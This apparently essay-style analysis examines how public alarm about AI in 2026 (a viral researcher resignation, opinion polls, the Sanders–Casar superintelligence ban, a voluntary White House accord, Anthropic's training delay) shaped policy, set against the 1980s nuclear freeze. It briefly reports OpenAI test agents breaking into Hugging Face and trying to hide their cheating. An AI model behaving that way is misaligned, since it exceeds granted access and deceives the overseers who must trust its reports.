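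Others give the protesters less credit. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates Reagan's turn towards conciliation to the winter of 1983–84, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. She puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, especially after a NATO exercise that November which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Other historians have shown that Reagan disliked nuclear weapons long before the protests against his own arsenal. The world's nuclear stockpile also kept growing until 1986.

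Reagan's missile defence plan is hard to count as evidence for either side. He announced it in March 1983, as the House was preparing to vote on the nuclear freeze, and it let him tell frightened voters that he too wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete. If the freeze movement contributed to that decision, it helped produce a weapons programme that most of its members strongly opposed.

### Why Coxon's post spread

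No AI warning has yet produced anything like the Central Park rally, but one in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than any before it. The lead-up began in July, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

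Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, posted his resignation on 8 September. Evan Hubinger backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon's post had reached 110 million views when Axios reported Hubinger's comments. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

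Better-known people had said similar things to much smaller audiences:

| Warning | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

The figures measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people read or believed it. Still, Coxon's post got about 18 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was much more senior.

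Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, hardly anyone objected to data centres. By September 2026, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies over their power bills may have been more willing to believe the worst about them. But opinion was already turning against data centres in February and March, when Sharma's warning got only a hundredth of the attention.

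Sharma did not have the July break-in or a senior colleague willing to confirm the story while still employed. Hubinger's support probably helped a great deal, since people find it easy to dismiss one unhappy employee. Luck may also have mattered, because, as Lichtenberg notes, an availability cascade can begin when an early post happens to catch on. One huge success and a handful of smaller cases are too few to show how much each of these contributed.

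### What the polls found

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, asking how big a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, with 17 per cent calling it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. About half thought that AI executives who gave such warnings believed them, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

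Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent.

The headline figures were 63 and 73 per cent, but almost the same share of people gave a strong answer in each poll (37 per cent in Politico's and 38 per cent in Quinnipiac's). The rest of each headline figure comes from people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could reasonably be somewhat concerned about it, so it is possible that hardly any of these respondents agree with Hubinger.

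Support for stopping AI also depends on which answers a pollster offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent chose a pause, on the grounds that AI was already good enough, and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent of people chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably prefer something in between.

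Much of this worry came too early to be credited to Coxon. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 per cent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that an AP-NORC poll found 64 per cent in October, a month after the warnings. The three pollsters used different methods, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, so small changes between the polls mean little, but there is no sign of a large jump.

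Quinnipiac's surveys allow a cleaner comparison because the same pollster asked the same question twice. In September, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly changed from March. The warnings, viewed more than 100 million times, apparently did little to change that opinion. They may have affected fear of extinction more, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a survey from 18–21 September.

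People had wanted regulation before September too. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 59 per cent of people wanted strict regulation and 25 per cent wanted as little as possible. Congress had still not passed a law when Coxon became known, so majority support in polls was not enough to produce one.

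### Belief without priority

A poll from early summer helps explain why it hadn't. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

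| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27) made AI a top issue, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be zero. Most of the voters who made AI a top issue did not expect extinction, and may have been worried about their jobs.

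Some people who expected human extinction but ranked it below two other problems may have agreed with the pollster without much thought. Others may have had a distant century in mind, or may have seen nothing a politician could do. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's political data, thinks AI stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. In the same survey, people opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where it is most advanced.

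Jain also warned politicians against taking comfort in the 6 per cent. Polls before 2022 showed that most Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to end the constitutional right to abortion, but not how badly ending it would hurt Republicans, an example of Key's latent opinion. If an AI disaster led even a third of the voters who expect extinction to base their vote on it, that third would make up about 9 per cent of the electorate, enough to decide many elections.

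The Argument's poll came before the September warnings, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. The AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and economic growth. Because the pollsters asked people to rate each goal separately, the results don't show which goal would matter most to them when they vote.

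The size of the protests suggests that the gap remains. In 2025 a few dozen people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in one of the best-known demonstrations against advanced AI at the time. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of what its caption calls "a small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. The caption gives no turnout figure, and other protests may have been larger, but there seems to be no record of an AI protest close to the size of the 1982 rally in New York.

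Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects. The local opponents believed in the harm, cared about it and knew which council meetings to attend. They mostly objected to electricity prices and to having data centres built near them. They may still have slowed AI development more than protesters worried about extinction, though companies blocked in one county can try to build in another.

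### The party divide

In 2023, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals worried that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent.

How far the parties disagree depends on the question. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and they split almost evenly overall but sharply by party. Set beside the other polls, the answers look like this:

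| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, May) | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk to humanity (Politico, September)* | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Development should pause (Politico, September)* | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Work with other countries on regulation (Fox News, May) | About 60% | About 40% | 20 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

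*People who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

Republicans and Democrats mostly share a general unease about AI. They differ much more on how serious the problem is and whether to work with foreign governments to solve it, which are the questions that matter most for reaching an international agreement.

Republicans may be following President Trump, who has championed the industry and played down the danger. Democrats may also be reacting against him and the technology executives who have appeared beside him. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. So Democrats were not always the warier party, and part of the change probably came after Trump returned to office. This pattern is consistent with Dan Kahan's work on how people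 take sides over risk.

### The Sanders bill and Trump's refusal

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders had already asked for a pause in August, and he referred to the July break-in at Hugging Face when he announced the bill. The break-in therefore explains the bill far better than the September warnings do. But Walker also noted that Sanders seemed to think there was an audience for tougher policy, so he may have been responding to latent public opinion too.

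He and Representative Greg Casar published the details on 23 September. As Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, the bill would:

- permanently ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or is capable of destroying humanity;
- also ban systems with early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify themselves;
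- pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules;
- make companies submit plans before they build a system and get approval before they release it;
- tell the government to seek international agreements on a ban.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, so a strict reader might say the deception clause already covers existing systems.

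Coxon's post probably made it easier to support Sanders and Casar's bill. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the post. Possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish their own plans, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Public concern is a good explanation for this rush, because ambitious politicians have good reason to anticipate what voters will care about in two years. But that concern didn't unite people behind a remedy. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised Sanders and Casar but declined to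 endorse their ban. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress.

Public concern did not change Trump's position. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win altogether. Fewer than half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, and 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI.

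Trump could ignore public concern about AI for two reasons. Republicans, whose support he needed most, were the least alarmed, and only 29 per cent of them called the risks very serious. Few Americans thought either party was better than the other on AI, so even voters who disapproved had no clear alternative. In terms of the four steps, belief was widespread but there was very little pressure on him. He may also have thought that slowing down would let China win. If so, more pressure might have changed his tone before it changed his policy.

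### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after the United Nations speech, Trump did sign a safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies promised independent audits and protection against systems gaining access where they shouldn't, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. All of this was voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

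Public concern probably influenced the timing a good deal. Three weeks earlier, Trump had shown no interest in new safeguards. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke about the need to build public confidence (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). The companies had reason to worry about it, since 74 per cent of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The break-in matters too, because the promise about access reads like a response to it.

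The public had much less influence on the accord's contents. In the same poll, 86 per cent of people wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The accord does not require anyone to slow down, and on the same day Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres over the objections of people living near them. When voters ask for action without specifying what it should be, the people negotiating an agreement can choose, and here they chose promises the companies were willing to make.

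The accord has since had some practical results. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors could embarrass a company that breaks its word, but whether the public finds out depends on what they are allowed to publish.

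Members of Congress want more than promises. By 4 December they had put forward three other major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator that power, but would not set binding federal safety standards for every company to meet.
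- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of these proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from a single backer. Public concern helps to explain why so many proposals appeared in one autumn, though members of Congress had also seen AI agents break into a real company. The lack of Republican support matches the party divide in the polls. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time in a field moving so fast that the July incident already seems dated.

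### Anthropic's delay

The clearest case of a company slowing down came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable.

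Staff pressure seems a better explanation for the delay than public opinion, which had not obviously changed between September and November. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and no law required it. Voters can't remove him, but his employees had more power over him because a company that depends on a few hundred specialists can't easily replace them. Coxon had already left, and some of those who stayed had said publicly that he was right. Anthropic's co-founders had also signed the July letter about "deliberately pacing" development, and Amodei used the same verb in his title.

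Other explanations are possible. Amodei had talked about catastrophic risk for years and may have needed no persuading. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for caution might reassure investors, although a late product usually worries them. The public may have influenced the company indirectly, through employees whose friends and families read the news in September. Someone would need Anthropic's internal messages to tell these explanations apart, much as historians needed Eisenhower's.

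It is also unclear whether the delay makes much difference. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors made no matching promise. In December 2026 forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a training delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
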